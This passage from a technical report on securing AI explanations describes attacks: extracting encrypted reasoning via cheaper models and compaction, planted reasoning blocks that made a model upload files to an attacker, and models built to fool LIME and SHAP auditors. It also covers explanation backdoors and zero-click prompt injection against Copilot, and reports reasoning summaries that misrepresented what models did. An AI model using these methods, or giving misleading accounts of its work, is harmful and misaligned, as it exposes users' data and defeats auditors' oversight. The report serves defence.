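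It was less clear whether an outsider could extract the contents of an encrypted reasoning block without the key. In one of Green's tests, a model reasoned about a social security number. When he moved the block to a new conversation on another account, the model there produced the number unprompted. But he could not do this reliably, because when he had told the model to keep a secret out of its reply, the model usually left it out, even after he moved the block. Anthropic told him it saw no security implications but might add a warning to its documentation. OpenAI said it could not reproduce his results, and he sent his test scripts too late. Green still advised both companies to stop accepting blocks from other conversations and accounts.

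That summer, Panfilov and colleagues gave a strong model's hidden reasoning block to a cheaper model from the same company and got the cheaper one to write out what it contained. Providers train their best models hard to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning, but their cheaper models have weaker defences and could read the same blocks. The method worked against Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A team watching the strong model for suspicious requests would have missed the extraction, because it took place in the cheaper model.

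Panfilov and colleagues had no original traces to compare with the recovered text, so they compared lengths. Providers report how many tokens (short pieces of text) a model uses for reasoning, because customers pay for them. Across 120 programming problems for each model, the median recovered trace was as long as the provider reported, and 82% to 89% of traces were within 5% of the reported length. Matching lengths don't prove that every word is right, but a cheaper model inventing the text would be unlikely to match them so often. The researchers estimate that decoding 10,000 long traces would cost about $720, or seven cents each.

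The attack failed on one model, Claude Fable 5, because no other Claude model could use the blocks it produced. At least one provider therefore already had a way to restrict a block to particular models. The researchers told the companies before publishing, and by August 2026 the attack no longer worked.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from 30 September, reports that others had also extracted hidden reasoning, by manipulating exchanges with the models. The operators did not break the encryption or reach stored conversations. The earliest activity OpenAI found was in the first week of July, about when Panfilov and colleagues were running their tests.

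In an August repair, OpenAI stopped customers from moving a reasoning block to a different model. In October, the security firm Xint showed that the repair had left a gap (Becker, 2026, *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling*). When a conversation grows too long, a model can condense it into a shorter encrypted record, a process called compaction. Compaction passed OpenAI's check because it ran on the same model that had produced the reasoning. The record could contain that reasoning, and other models could still read it. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 23 October, about two months after Xint found it, and paid Xint $6,000. Xint did not report training a model on what it recovered (Mascellino, 2026, *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*).

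Xint's finding suggests that any provider should list everything its systems make from a trace, including condensed conversations and summaries, and check that each one carries the same restrictions as the original block.

### What the blocks gave away about users

Encoded reasoning blocks can expose customers' sensitive information as well as providers' secrets. Programmers often publish records of their sessions with AI agents, and these records include the blocks. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such sessions from public websites, decoded 315,320 blocks, and found at least one sensitive item in 328 sessions (4.9%).

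The paper gives several totals for the leaked items because it counts them at different stages. A language model first flagged 27,165 blocks as possibly sensitive. A stricter check covered 6,950 of those and confirmed 1,028, which contained 2,194 items. Many were repeats, and removing these left 941:

| Type of item | All sessions | Without benchmark sessions | Found only in the hidden reasoning |
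|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 367 | 204 | 13 |
| Passwords, keys and other credentials | 182 | 126 | 16 |
| Technical identifiers | 363 | 351 | 30 |
| Other | 29 | 23 | 5 |
| Total | 941 | 704 | 64 |

The paper's total of 912 is the sum of the left-hand column, excluding "other". The middle column leaves out benchmark sessions, in which researchers test agents on set tasks, often with invented people's details. The 4.9% figure includes those sessions, so it doesn't measure how often real users leaked something. The right-hand column counts the items from the middle column that appeared nowhere in the visible session.

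The harm is also somewhat smaller than the count of 704 suggests, because 279 of the items are file or repository paths, which are usually less dangerous to leak than a password. The 62 API keys, which let software use a paid service, are more serious. Eleven of them appeared only in the hidden reasoning. A thief could have read the other 51 in the visible session without decoding the blocks. But if every user had removed the keys from the visible text before publishing, all 62 would still have been in the blocks.

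The real number of leaks could be higher or lower. The stricter check covered only about a quarter of the flagged blocks, and its instructions were to count doubtful items as real.

Asking an agent to remove private details from a session can itself cause a leak, because the model often lists those details in its reasoning so that it knows what to remove. At the lender, a complaints officer might ask the assistant to take an applicant's name and debts out of a transcript before sending it to a vendor. The visible transcript would be clean, but the attached reasoning block could contain both. The lender checks its logs by searching for an invented income of £31,417, but it can't check the block this way because it can't read it, so it has to look for the block itself and delete it.

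Blocks can also carry instructions into a system. Panfilov and colleagues took a block in which a model had accepted a rule about backing up presentations to an outside server, and added it to a new conversation. When they asked for a script to edit a slide, the model treated the rule as its own earlier thinking and wrote a script that edited the slide and also uploaded the presentation to the attacker's server. There was no mention of an upload in the visible conversation. The lender's portal should therefore never accept blocks from an applicant's browser, and should send the provider only blocks it stored itself.

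### How strong the accusations of copying are

OpenAI linked parts of the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence. Anthropic says it matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check this, and both companies compete with the firms they accuse.

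In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, issued a joint warning about large-scale distillation. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and listed the extraction of reasoning among the companies' tactics. The agencies may have their own evidence, but they also have a stake in the technological rivalry with China.

Panfilov and colleagues ran a test that relies on neither. They took 30 difficult exam questions and gave Kimi K3, Moonshot's open model, the first 1% of Claude Opus 4.8's decoded reasoning on each. Kimi K3 wrote the rest of the reasoning and the whole answer. On 29 of the 30 questions, its answers shared more words and short phrases with Claude's than when it started from scratch. On scientific and technical questions, the average overlap rose from 0.16 to 0.31. The overlap barely changed for Inkling, another open model.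 It also didn't change significantly for Kimi K3 when the opening came from Inkling, so the effect doesn't come from borrowed reasoning in general.

This result is what one would expect if Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Claude's reasoning, but the researchers stress that it can't prove that Moonshot did so. Kimi K3 might instead have learned Claude's style from replies that people had posted online. The test makes copying more plausible, but it doesn't show how Moonshot would have obtained the text, or how much of it.

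### Comparing the repairs

Copyists decode reasoning that they have paid for through their own accounts. Strangers decode blocks that they find in other people's logs. Some attackers plant blocks in sessions they expect others to continue. No single repair handles all three well:

| Repair | Copyist with their own accounts | Stranger with a leaked log | Planted block | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
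| Keep traces on the provider's servers | Has no block to move, but can still try to persuade the model | Stopped | Stopped | The provider stores more customer data |
| Tie each block to an account | No effect | Stopped | Stopped | Colleagues can't continue each other's sessions |
| Tie each block to a conversation and model | Can't use a weaker model | Stopped | Stopped | Harder to condense conversations or switch models |
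| Filter the model's output | Hindered | Hindered | No effect | Some honest replies blocked |
| Close suspicious accounts | Slowed | Little effect | Little effect | Identity checks for everyone |
| Remove blocks before sharing logs | No effect | Stopped, for logs shared from now on | Stopped, if the recipient removes them | Nobody can resume the session exactly |

If the provider stores the reasoning on its own servers, it gives the customer's software only a random reference number, so a leaked log contains no reasoning to decode. The provider still has to check that the number belongs to the account using it, just as the lender's report store does. Customers who chose a service that keeps no data would have to give up that arrangement.

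Tying a block to an account is the cheapest change, since the provider already knows who is making each request. Tying it to a conversation is harder, because people legitimately start new branches, condense old messages and switch to cheaper models halfway through. Panfilov and colleagues propose a chain in which the code for each block depends on the one before:

τₙ₊₁ = H(user ∥ session ∥ H(τₙ ∥ salt₂) ∥ salt₁)

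The provider joins the previous block end to end with salts, which are extra values that make the result harder to guess, then hashes the combined data and includes the hash in the next block's tag. The provider rejects a block taken out of its conversation because it no longer has the right predecessor. An attacker could still replay a whole conversation in order, but would need all of it, which makes decoding large numbers of stray blocks impractical.

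According to Panfilov and colleagues, the repairs providers made in August largely follow this approach. OpenAI has since added a related rule. O'Shei reports that if anyone edits an earlier message, the API drops the reasoning that followed it.

None of this protects blocks that people have already published unless the provider also stops accepting the old keys, which ends honest customers' saved sessions too. Panfilov and colleagues suggest letting customers exchange old blocks for new ones during a fixed period, after proving that the sessions are theirs.

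Filters search a model's output for text that looks like hidden reasoning, however the attacker obtained it. OpenAI's filters also check the requests that a model sends to other software, which could otherwise leak the reasoning undetected. But a filter can only catch text it recognises, and Becker got past OpenAI's usage-policy filters with a simple formatting change.

Closing accounts works best against large campaigns, but one network that Anthropic investigated ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those it lost. It also mixed its copying requests with ordinary requests from other customers. Someone who decodes a few published logs would attract no attention.

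Of the repairs in the table, the lender can make only the last one itself, which is to delete the blocks when an applicant's conversation ends. This causes little inconvenience because the applicant can always start a new conversation. If the lender has already shared transcripts with blocks attached, it should assume that someone could have read all of the model's reasoning, and replace any passwords or keys it contained.

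### What encryption can't hide

A model has to read its own earlier reasoning to continue from it, however the provider protects the blocks. An attacker who persuades the model to repeat that reasoning doesn't need to break the encryption. Panfilov and colleagues therefore call encrypted reasoning "semi-hidden" at best and advise customers never to rely on it to keep a secret.

The length of a model's reasoning can also reveal a secret. Green put a secret of eight binary digits in a model's instructions and told it never to disclose them. He arranged for the model to do far more work when a digit was 1 than when it was 0, while its visible reply stayed the same. Over 80 trials, ten for each digit, the length of the reasoning indicated which digits were 1. The time the model took to reply gave a similar signal, so an attacker wouldn't need to see the reasoning blocks.

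The lender's best protection against this is to keep the secret away from the model altogether. Better encryption wouldn't help. The assistant doesn't need information about the investigation to explain a refusal, so the lender can pass any question about that broker to a member of staff without giving the model the reason.

### How much OpenAI's defences changed

In November 2026, OpenAI published results from its own test of attacks that try to extract reasoning from earlier messages. O'Shei reports that the attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

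A copyist who wants 10,000 traces would need about 18,500 attempts at the old success rate and five million at the new one. Five million is feasible, since MiniMax alone is said to have made 13 million exchanges with Claude. But five million attempts are much harder to hide than 18,500, which gives OpenAI a better chance of closing the accounts before the copyist finishes.

Reasoning from the current request may be easier to extract. DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a machine-written Chinese news summary, reports that the success rate for extracting it fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. If that is right, someone trying to copy the model's reasoning would choose this method and need about 1.1 million attempts.

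Both figures are for attacks that OpenAI had thought to test. Xint's method got past a fix that had completely stopped the published attack, so a success rate near zero on known attacks is weak evidence that a new attack will fail.

### When an approximate trace is enough

Blocking access to a model's exact reasoning traces matters less if people copying the model can do nearly as well without them. Panfilov and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, who put 10,000 questions to GPT-5.4 mini and collected only its visible answers and reasoning summaries. They trained a separate model to turn these into plausible full reasoning. A small student model trained on that reasoning scored 76.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 68.4% for one trained on the answers alone.

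In a 2026 workshop paper, Javaheri and colleagues argue that approximate traces may suffice if the copyist then trains the student further. This could work with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The training can't strengthen a correct answer that never appears. Suppose a student solves a certain kind of problem once in 10,000 attempts. With 64 attempts per problem, the chance of at least one success is about 0.6%, so the student would rarely have a correct answer to learn from. If approximate traces, even ones full of errors, raise the student's success rate to one in 50, that chance rises to about 73%.

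OpenAI's comparison suggests the opposite, because its student models did better with exact traces even after a light round of reinforcement learning. But it compared exact traces with summaries, whereas Zhang and colleagues first expanded the summaries into full reasoning. Heavier training might also narrow the difference. An experiment would settle the question if it trained some students on exact traces and others on reconstructed traces from the same teacher, then gave both groups the same large amount of further training.

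If Javaheri and colleagues are right, protecting the blocks mainly makes copying more expensive. Copyists can also use the summaries, so providers might be tempted to make those vaguer, and honest users would then see even less of the model's reasoning.

### What users lose

O'Shei objects that users pay for the reasoning and need it to check the work. An AI agent may act for hours on a company's systems, and its reasoning is often the first sign that it has stopped following instructions. A user who sees the problem there can stop the agent before it deletes something, instead of finding out afterwards from its actions.

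Summaries are a poor replacement for the full reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues estimated that the decoded traces were about five times as long as the summaries. Some summaries also misrepresented the traces. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 recognised a competition problem and stated the correct answer before doing any work, but the summary described an orderly attempt to solve it. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning was a dense count of possible cases, while the summary discussed how to format the reply and contained no mathematics. The researchers found a considerable number of misleading summaries but did not measure how common they are.

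A misleading summary could cause harm at the lender. Suppose the assistant tells an applicant that paying off £10,000 of debt would lead to approval. According to the summary, the assistant checked the applicant's file, but the full trace shows that it never opened the file and guessed from a typical case. A complaints officer who reads only the summary would wrongly confirm the advice.

Some of the decoded reasoning from GPT models was so compressed and repetitive that a complaints officer would struggle to follow it, even with the full trace. A model can also reach an answer for reasons it never writes down. But an incomplete trace can still expose a mistake that a user would otherwise miss.

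Providers have a good reason to hide traces that contain dangerous information, and a commercial reason to hide the rest. Neither is a strong reason to withhold a trace about a customer's own data from that customer. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers could stop encrypting the reasoning of older models, which are less attractive to copy. They also argue that millions of users would notice problems that a few safety researchers inside the companies miss.

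Providers could also limit the number of traces they release, because someone checking an agent needs only a few, far fewer than the thousands needed to copy a model. As with the lender's explanations, the limit would have to apply to verified people or companies rather than accounts. If each account could see five traces a day, the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic found could have collected 120,000 a day.

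Until providers offer something like this, the lender can rely on evidence other than the model's own account. Its software can record which files the assistant opened, what it looked up and what it told the applicant. In the example above, that record would show that the assistant never opened the loan file. Where staff need to read the reasoning, the lender can run a downloadable model on its own computers and see the whole trace. It would then have to protect the traces as carefully as the loan files, because the traces may repeat anything in those files.

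## Preventing falsified explanations and unsafe citations

Even when only the right people can see an explanation, someone who controls the model, the explainer or the application can falsify the stated reasons without changing the decision. If a chatbot cites documents, its citations can also reveal private files or carry data out of the company.

### A model that recognises the explainer

LIME and SHAP learn about a model by sending it artificial inputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest company can build a model that recognises these inputs and treats them differently:

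e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f is the biased model that makes the real decisions, and ψ is a harmless model that responds to the explainer's queries. A detector, trained on real records and altered copies of them, selects which model to use. Detection is often easy because mixing two people's records can produce combinations that nobody has, such as being 20 years old and having lived at one address for 25 years.

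Slack and colleagues made f as biased as possible, so that it decided by a single sensitive feature. They then counted how often a harmless feature took first place in the explanation instead:

| Data | Sensitive feature | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Real decisions that still matched f (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| 1,994 US communities | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 75% |
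| 1,000 German loan applicants | Sex | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The versions built to fool LIME matched f on every real decision. When the target was SHAP, the harmless model made a different decision from f for one in five real applicants in the German loan data, so a lender would have to give up some of its discrimination to hide the rest. The German figures come from only 100 test applicants. The experiments also don't show how well the method would hide a milder bias mixed in with legitimate reasons.

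How well a model hides its bias from LIME and SHAP depends on how accurately its detector distinguishes artificial inputs from real ones. When the detector couldn't distinguish them, both methods correctly named race as the most important feature. LIME kept doing so until the detector was fairly accurate, then failed almost completely. SHAP began to fail with a much less accurate detector, but only a very accurate one hid the bias fully.

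### An audit that blames income

Suppose the lender adds the applicant's district to its form, and most residents of District A belong to an ethnic minority. The lender's real rule refuses everyone from District A and approves everyone else, so district is a proxy for ethnicity. Its harmless rule, used only on artificial inputs, approves anyone who earns at least £38,000.

An auditor asks why the model refused an applicant from District A who earns £32,000. SHAP compares the applicant with an average borrower who earns £38,000 and lives in District B:

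| Income | District | Kind of input | Real rule alone | Disguised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £38,000 | B | Artificial | Approve | Approve |
| £32,000 | B | Artificial | Approve | Refuse |
| £38,000 | A | Artificial | Refuse | Approve |
| £32,000 | A | Real | Refuse | Refuse |

If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, SHAP gives income 0 and district −1 under the real rule, because changing the income never affects the decision. With the disguised model, it gives income −1 and district 0, so the auditor sees income as the only reason for the refusal. The attributions add up correctly in both cases, so the check that caught an explanation from the wrong model would not catch this one.

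The disguise is weaker for an applicant from District A who earns £50,000. The model approves all three artificial inputs and refuses only the real application. SHAP attributes the refusal to whichever feature it reveals last, and averaging over both orders gives each feature −½. An auditor should ask why an income well above average counted against the applicant. Slack and colleagues found a similar effect when their harmless model used two features. SHAP has to divide the whole difference from the average prediction among the features, and it attributed some of that difference to race. The attack then succeeded in only 67% to 71% of cases.

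The auditor can get better evidence from real applications. Suppose the files contain 200 applicants from each district with similar incomes, debts and payment histories. If the lender refused all 200 from District A and approved all 200 from District B, income can't be the reason. The disguise can't hide this pattern, because the model applies its real rule to real applicants. A smaller gap would be harder to interpret, since the two groups might differ in ways the files don't record.

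If the auditor changes the district on a real application and resubmits it, the detector may flag the changed application as artificial. The auditor should also use decisions that the lender made before it knew which cases the audit would cover.

### Choosing the comparison

A company can get a misleading explanation from an unaltered model by choosing the reference data. Suppose the lender's weighted sum subtracts 40 points for anyone who lives in District A. If 10% of the reference borrowers live there, the district's attribution for a refused resident is −40 × 0.9 = −36. If 90% of them live there, it is −40 × 0.1 = −4. Both are correct SHAP values, but the second makes the district look unimportant.

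An auditor can detect this because the average score falls by 32 points when the lender swaps one set of reference borrowers for the other. The auditor can compare the average score with the average for all past borrowers or, better, draw the reference records at random.

This conflicts with the advice to replace real reference records with an average one to protect past borrowers. Slack and colleagues found that a reference record of all zeros helped their disguise. They didn't test an average record, but any single invented record may make artificial inputs easier to recognise. The lender can keep the average for its daily service and let the auditor use real records on the lender's computers.

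Pachl and colleagues also describe attacks that alter the explainer itself. An altered explainer could move 36 points from "district" to "income" without changing the total. The auditor can catch this by running a separate copy of the explanation software on the same model.

### Small changes to an application

The attacker can also alter the input slightly, from x to x′, to change the explanation without changing the decision. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) traces the first such attack to Ghorbani and colleagues. Their attack changes an image in many small steps, each in the direction that alters the explanation most, while keeping the total change below a limit and the predicted class the same.

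The lender's weighted sum gives an attacker little to work with, since £20 of debt moves an attribution by a tenth of a point. But suppose a new model takes off points only for the applicant's larger problem, either five points per £1,000 of debt or 30 per late payment. An applicant has two late payments and about £12,000 of debt, so the two problems are almost equal:

| | Debt of £11,990 | Debt of £12,010 |
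|---|---|---|
| Points taken off | 60.00 | 60.05 |
| Gradient for debt, per £1,000 | 0 | −5 |
| Gradient for late payments | −30 | 0 |
| SHAP attribution for debt | −4.975 | −5.050 |
| SHAP attribution for late payments | −5.025 | −5.000 |

A difference of £20 reverses the gradient explanation. The SHAP values hardly change, but their order does, so an applicant who receives only ranked reasons would still see a different main reason. The lender should present reasons as equal when their attributions are this close.

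Pachl and colleagues found that most attacks on explanations assume the attacker has access to the model's parameters and knows the explanation method. This suggests that developers and other insiders are more likely attackers than applicants, who gain little by falsifying their own reasons. A staff member could mislead the auditor by altering the files before handing them over.

### Triggers planted in training

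*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes backdoors that control a model's explanation as well as its prediction. The model gives correct predictions and ordinary explanations unless the input contains a particular pattern, in which case it gives the prediction and explanation the attacker chose.

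At the lender, a dishonest developer could train a neural network to approve any application with an income ending in £37. An ordinary backdoor might show up in the explanation as a huge attribution for those final digits. The developer could prevent that by also training the model to produce explanations that attribute the approval to a good payment record. Security teams sometimes use explanations to look for backdoors, and Noppel's case studies include an attack on such a defence.

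Noppel also describes a composite attack, in which poisoned training data causes the false prediction and a small change to each later input produces the harmless explanation. The attacker can therefore cause the false prediction by contributing training records, without running the training.

The lender can look for frequently used triggers by counting the approved applications that contain them. If about 1% of incomes should end in 37, 10,000 approved applications should include about 100 such incomes, and usually between 80 and 120. A count of 160 would need an investigation, but this check would miss a developer who used the trigger for five friends. A more thorough check is to have a second team retrain the model from reviewed data and code. If the two models give different decisions on a case that isn't close to the cut-off, the lender should find out why.

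### How far the defences go

A second explanation method is the easiest defence to add. Models that Slack and colleagues built to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP, but those built to fool SHAP sometimes fooled LIME too. In an example from Baniecki and Biecek, an attacker changed one method's explanation of an image, but the average of the explanations from three other methods resisted the change.

Averaging a compromised method with others reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. If the compromised method gives income a score of −40 and two others give −10, the average is −20, while the median (the middle value) stays at −10. An attacker who knows which methods the auditor uses can try to fool them all, so agreement is weak evidence that the explanation is true. Disagreement is a reason to look at the case, though uncompromised methods also disagree because they measure different things.

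Noppel proposes training the model on inputs altered to mislead its explanations, so that small changes to an input affect the explanations less. This training doesn't remove a trigger that a developer planted on purpose.

Signed records protect the explanation after the explainer has produced it. When the lender makes a decision, a separate program can compute

signature = S(private key, application, decision, model version, reference data, explanation)

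Only the holder of the private key can create a signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone later changes "district" to "income" in the report, the check fails. The explainer shouldn't hold the private key, because anyone who took over the explainer could then sign false reports.

A signature would also be valid on the disguised model's false explanation, since the explainer did produce it. To make signatures useful against a dishonest lender, the auditor needs a hash of the model file before the audit begins. The hash changes if anyone alters the file, so the lender can't swap in a cleaner model for the audit unnoticed. An outside party should also hold dated copies of the signatures, or the lender could rewrite old records and sign them again.

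| Falsification | Second method | Tests on real applications | Signed records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that recognises artificial inputs | Sometimes catches it | Catch it, given enough similar applicants | Miss it |
| Selective reference data | Misses it if both methods use the same data | Catch a large bias | Show which data the lender used |
| Small change to the input | Often catches it | Miss it | Catch it if the lender signed the original |
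| Hidden trigger | Uncertain | Catch it only if the trigger is among them | Miss it, unless someone added it after approval |
| Report edited later | Catches a large change | Miss it | Catch it |

### Whether the reader may see the source

Answers that cite sources need different checks. For example, the lender's chat assistant might answer staff questions about company policy and open cases, and list its sources under each answer.

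A complaints officer asks the system why a broker's applications take so long, and the answer lists a source called "Suspected payslip fraud: Harbour Brokers". The officer can't open the file, but the title reveals the investigation. A snippet would reveal more, and even "one result hidden" would reveal that a hidden source exists.

The software has to check which files the user may access before it searches. If it searches everything and removes forbidden links afterwards, the model has already processed the forbidden files and may repeat their contents in the answer. Telkom University's *Architecting secure Generative AI applications* recommends fetching data with the user's own identity, so that a malicious user can't use the assistant to reach data they couldn't already access.

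Search indexes usually divide documents into short passages, and each passage needs the same permissions as its document. These permissions can go out of date. If the index copies them overnight, an officer who leaves the fraud team in the morning could still search the team's files until the next day. The software should check the current permission for every passage before giving it to the model, and again when the reader opens a citation.

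To test this, the lender can put an invented word in a restricted document and search for it from an account without access. The search should return the same result as a search for a word that appears in no document.

### An email that gave Copilot instructions

Permission checks don't help when the attacker uses the victim's own access. In January 2025, the research group Aim Labs reported EchoLeak, an attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's emails, files and chats. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10.

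The attack was a form of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in text it should treat as information. An outsider sent an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its search could retrieve that email along with private documents. The email's instructions led Copilot to put the most sensitive information it had into the web address of an image. The employee's browser then tried to load the image, which sent the information to the attacker's server. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

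Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how the attack got past four safeguards:

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looked for hidden instructions | The email read like a request to its human recipient |
| A filter that removed outside links and images | It missed an alternative way of writing them |
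| A list of sites from which the page could load images | A Microsoft service on the list would fetch other addresses |
| References to the sources of the answer | The email told Copilot not to mention it |

The last failure also made the explanation false. The employee saw an answer and perhaps some sources, but not the email that had influenced the answer. A list of citations shows what the model mentioned, which can differ from what it processed.

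*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement in June. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. Ravia's company sells protection against such attacks, but Microsoft's fix supports the technical account. The programmer Willison (2025) points out that a dozen other products had already leaked data in similar ways, through links that users had to click. He traces all these leaks to a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out.

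### The same weakness in 2026

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a flaw in Copilot's enterprise search that an attacker could exploit if the victim clicked one link. It was a genuine Microsoft link that contained instructions, and Copilot followed them by finding an email and putting its title into an image address. In the demonstration, the title contained a security code, so the title alone would have been useful to an attacker.

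Microsoft's software made the answer harmless only after it was complete. By then the browser, which displayed the text as it arrived, had already requested the image. As before, the page restricted the sites it could contact, but an approved service, this time Bing's image search, fetched the attacker's address. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

The EchoLeak team, now part of the security company Cato Networks, published three more attacks on 3 December 2026 (Simonovich, 2026, *ReLeak*). Each began with an email that the victim didn't need to open. Data could then leave through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran in a closed environment (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*). According to Microsoft's documentation, this environment blocked outgoing traffic, but the block failed. Microsoft fixed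 the three flaws between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks that used them. The researchers think "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*).

### Limiting what hidden instructions can reach

Filters for hidden instructions help, but an attacker can keep trying. If a filter has an independent 99% chance of catching each malicious email, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Microsoft advises developers to expect some attacks to succeed and, like ETSI, recommends least privilege.

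At the lender, an applicant could hide instructions in a letter uploaded with a complaint. If the complaints officer's assistant can search every loan file, those instructions might make it gather information about other people's debts. The lender should give the assistant access to only that applicant's file while it works on the complaint. The hidden instructions could then reach only the applicant's data and the officer's conversation about the case, which shouldn't contain secrets.

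Reddy and Gujral also suggest marking outside text so that the model treats it only as information. Microsoft (2025) uses one such technique, Spotlighting. This approach depends on the model following the marks. Excluding outside emails from the search is more reliable, but the assistant then can't answer questions about them.

### Plain text and restricted links

The lender can prevent data from leaking through images by displaying answers as plain text. If the model writes the code for an image, the reader sees the code and the browser requests nothing. This has to apply to all text as it appears, including error messages and previews. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes another Copilot flaw, now fixed, in which data could leak through a web page preview.

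Readers still need links to the sources, but the model shouldn't write the addresses, because it could add private data to them, such as an applicant's income. It can return a document number instead, like 318. The lender's software then confirms that document 318 was among the search results, checks the reader's permission again, and adds the title and address from its own records.

Fixed addresses can still leak a user's data if the assistant visits outside websites by itself. An attacker could set up ten pages, one for each digit, and hide instructions that make the assistant visit pages 3, 2, 0, 0 and 0. The attacker could then read an income of £32,000 from the website's log, although every address was on the approved list. Willison praised how a tool that lets Claude read web pages was designed to prevent such leaks, then reported in 2026 that the researcher Ayush Paul had found a hole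 in it.

An assistant that explains credit decisions does not need to browse the web. The lender can restrict the assistant's links to the lender's own documents, block its other outgoing connections, and remove from the list of approved destinations any service that fetches other web addresses on request. Testers can then plant a document that instructs the assistant to load an image from a server they control. If the server receives any request, the system has failed the test.

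### Checking the claim against its source

A citation can link safely to a real document that doesn't support the assistant's claim. Suppose the assistant tells a refused applicant that paying off £5,000 of debt will lead to approval, and cites the lender's policy on reapplying. That policy only sets a three-month wait before reapplying. Paying off the debt would raise the applicant's score from 530 to 555, which is still below the 580 needed for approval.

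Software can confirm that a quotation appears word for word in the cited version of the document, and that every figure in the answer appears in the source or comes from a calculation the software has repeated. For a claim about a score, the lender should run the scoring model and use its result. A person or a second language model has to judge whether a passage supports a sentence that paraphrases it.

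A second model can make mistakes, and may follow instructions hidden in the passage. It should have access only to the claim and the passage, have no tools, and answer "supported", "unsupported" or "unclear". The assistant can then leave out any claim not marked "supported" or pass the question to staff.

The lender should also have people check a random sample of citations. If they read 200 and all of them support their claims, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, by the usual rule of dividing three by the sample size. With 1,000 cited claims a day, up to about 15 would be unsupported.

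An accurately cited claim can still be false. For example, an applicant's letter may falsely state an income of £64,000, and the assistant may cite the letter accurately. The display should show who wrote each source and whether the lender has verified it, so that the officer reads "according to the applicant's letter" and asks for a payslip.

For each answer, the software should keep its own list of the passages it gave the model. Hidden instructions in those passages can't change this list. If an answer cites two policy pages but the list also includes an email from an unknown sender, the officer can read that email before relying on the answer.
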